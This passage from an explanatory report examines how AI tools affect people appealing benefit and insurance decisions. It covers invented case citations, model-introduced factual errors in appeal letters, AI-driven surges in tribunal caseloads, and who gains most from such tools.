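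Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, also designed for helpers, working with social counsellors on an interface for understanding and contesting a welfare fraud-detection system. Counsellors are a sensible choice of user because one who learns the system can use that knowledge for hundreds of clients, but this approach leaves out anyone who never finds a counsellor.

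Claims about tools that claimants use directly need a proper comparison. If a company's customers won 80 percent of their Medicare Advantage appeals, their success rate would be slightly below the rate for everyone who appealed in 2023. A better measure would be how many people appealed who would otherwise have given up. Researchers could test for this by offering the tool to a random half of the people an insurer had refused and counting successful appeals in both halves.

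Companies have sometimes made claims about their tools that they had not tested. The American company DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, said the company had never checked whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case.

### Invented citations

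In 2023 Felicity Harber, who had no lawyer, appealed to a UK tax tribunal against a penalty from HMRC. She cited nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won on similar grounds, but none of them existed. The tribunal concluded that a system such as ChatGPT had made them up, accepted that Harber had not known they were fake, and rejected her appeal.

Lawyers have made the same mistake, even though they know where to look up a case. Someone in Harber's position may not know that a free database of judgments exists, or that a convincing case name needs checking. People who can't pay for advice are therefore the most likely to rely on a chatbot and the least likely to catch its errors. The same is true of people who get poorer answers because of how they write.

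In most benefit appeals, however, the facts matter much more than earlier cases, so invented facts are the greater danger. Suppose Elena asks a model to strengthen her letter, and it writes that she "cannot climb stairs". Her English isn't good enough to notice that this differs from what she said, so she signs it. The tribunal now has a letter that contradicts her interview, in which she said she could climb stairs. This time the error came from the model she used, and it makes an honest claimant with a good case look like a liar.

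### Crowded tribunals and mass filing

A tool that makes it easier to appeal will also increase the number of appeals. Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in demand for government services in 12 countries and found 84 cases that officials or a reputable outside source attributed to the public's use of AI. Officials made that link in 58 of them. In most of the 84 cases, people used language models to write long, legally polished text and then submitted it by hand.

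Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. A judge has to read those pages to find out whether they contain a valid point, so the claimant saves time by shifting work to the court.

The researchers acknowledge that their study cannot measure how much of any surge AI caused. They included only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out, and officials with a backlog have a reason to blame AI rather than their own staffing. A rise in appeals can also be good news if the new appellants were wrongly refused and would previously have given up. The researchers found no evidence that claimants in the German courts had become more likely to win.

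Britain's social security tribunal received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026, up from 30,000 a year earlier. It closed 31,000 cases in those three months and had about 129,000 open at the end of June, more than a year's work at that pace. The official statistics do not mention AI as a cause. The tribunal had also been slowing down, closing 14 percent fewer cases in 2025/26 than in the year before, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for January to March.

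If the extra British appeals were mostly weak, the overturn rate should fall. It has stayed at 60 percent, but appeals that ended in spring 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average, so many of them began before the surge. Results from the next year will be much better evidence of who the new appellants are.

Companies can also file in bulk. Long before language models, claims firms sent in template claims for flight delays and personal injuries for a share of the payout, and AI makes each claim cheaper to produce. In the Netherlands, where objections to property tax valuations surged, the government changed the law to stop intermediaries collecting fees on some kinds of objection. A few people use AI dishonestly. In Brazil, some have applied for disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, which gives officials a reason to doubt real ones.

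Governments can respond by adding staff and redesigning forms, but that is slow. Charging a fee, limiting the number of requests or making people attend in person is quicker. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-written ones. Such measures work, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. A £50 fee might stop Elena but would hardly deter a claims company with a promising case. The researchers recommend that agencies check now which services are exposed, so that they have alternatives to fees when requests surge.

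### Who gains most

The two invented groups from earlier can show how the benefits of AI might be distributed. Suppose a free tool gets everyone through two of the five steps, understanding the letter and gathering the evidence, which leaves three. Suppose also that the extra appeals lengthen the wait, so the share of people who can bear it falls from 80 to 70 percent in the better-placed group and from 50 to 30 percent in the worse-placed group.

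| | Better-placed group | Worse-placed group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | 33% | 3% |
| Everybody has the tool | 51% | 13% |
| Everybody has the tool, and waits are longer | 45% | 8% |
| A person without the tool, when waits are longer | 29% | 2% |

The tool quadruples the worse-placed group's chance of finishing and raises the better-placed group's by about half, so the people who needed the most help gain the most in relative terms. In absolute terms, the better-placed group gains more, with 18 more people in every 100 finishing, compared with 9 more in the worse-placed group. This is because fear, deadlines and the wait still stop most of the people the tool has helped. Both measures are correct, and a government or company can choose which to report.

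The bottom row is the most worrying. People who don't use the tool end up worse off than before anyone had it, because other people's appeals have lengthened the queue. They are likely to be those who are offline, read poorly or are afraid to type their troubles into a machine. The most capable AI systems also cost money, so the tool may not reach everyone.

The person most likely to benefit is someone who reads and writes well, has a good case and can't afford a lawyer. Rich claimants already had lawyers. A company that files thousands of claims may gain more than any single claimant. For someone like Elena, a free chatbot is much better than no help, particularly if it works in Romanian. She would gain more from an adviser who uses one, because an adviser can check that the letter matches what she meant, ring the office when it doesn't reply and persuade her that appealing won't get her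 into trouble.
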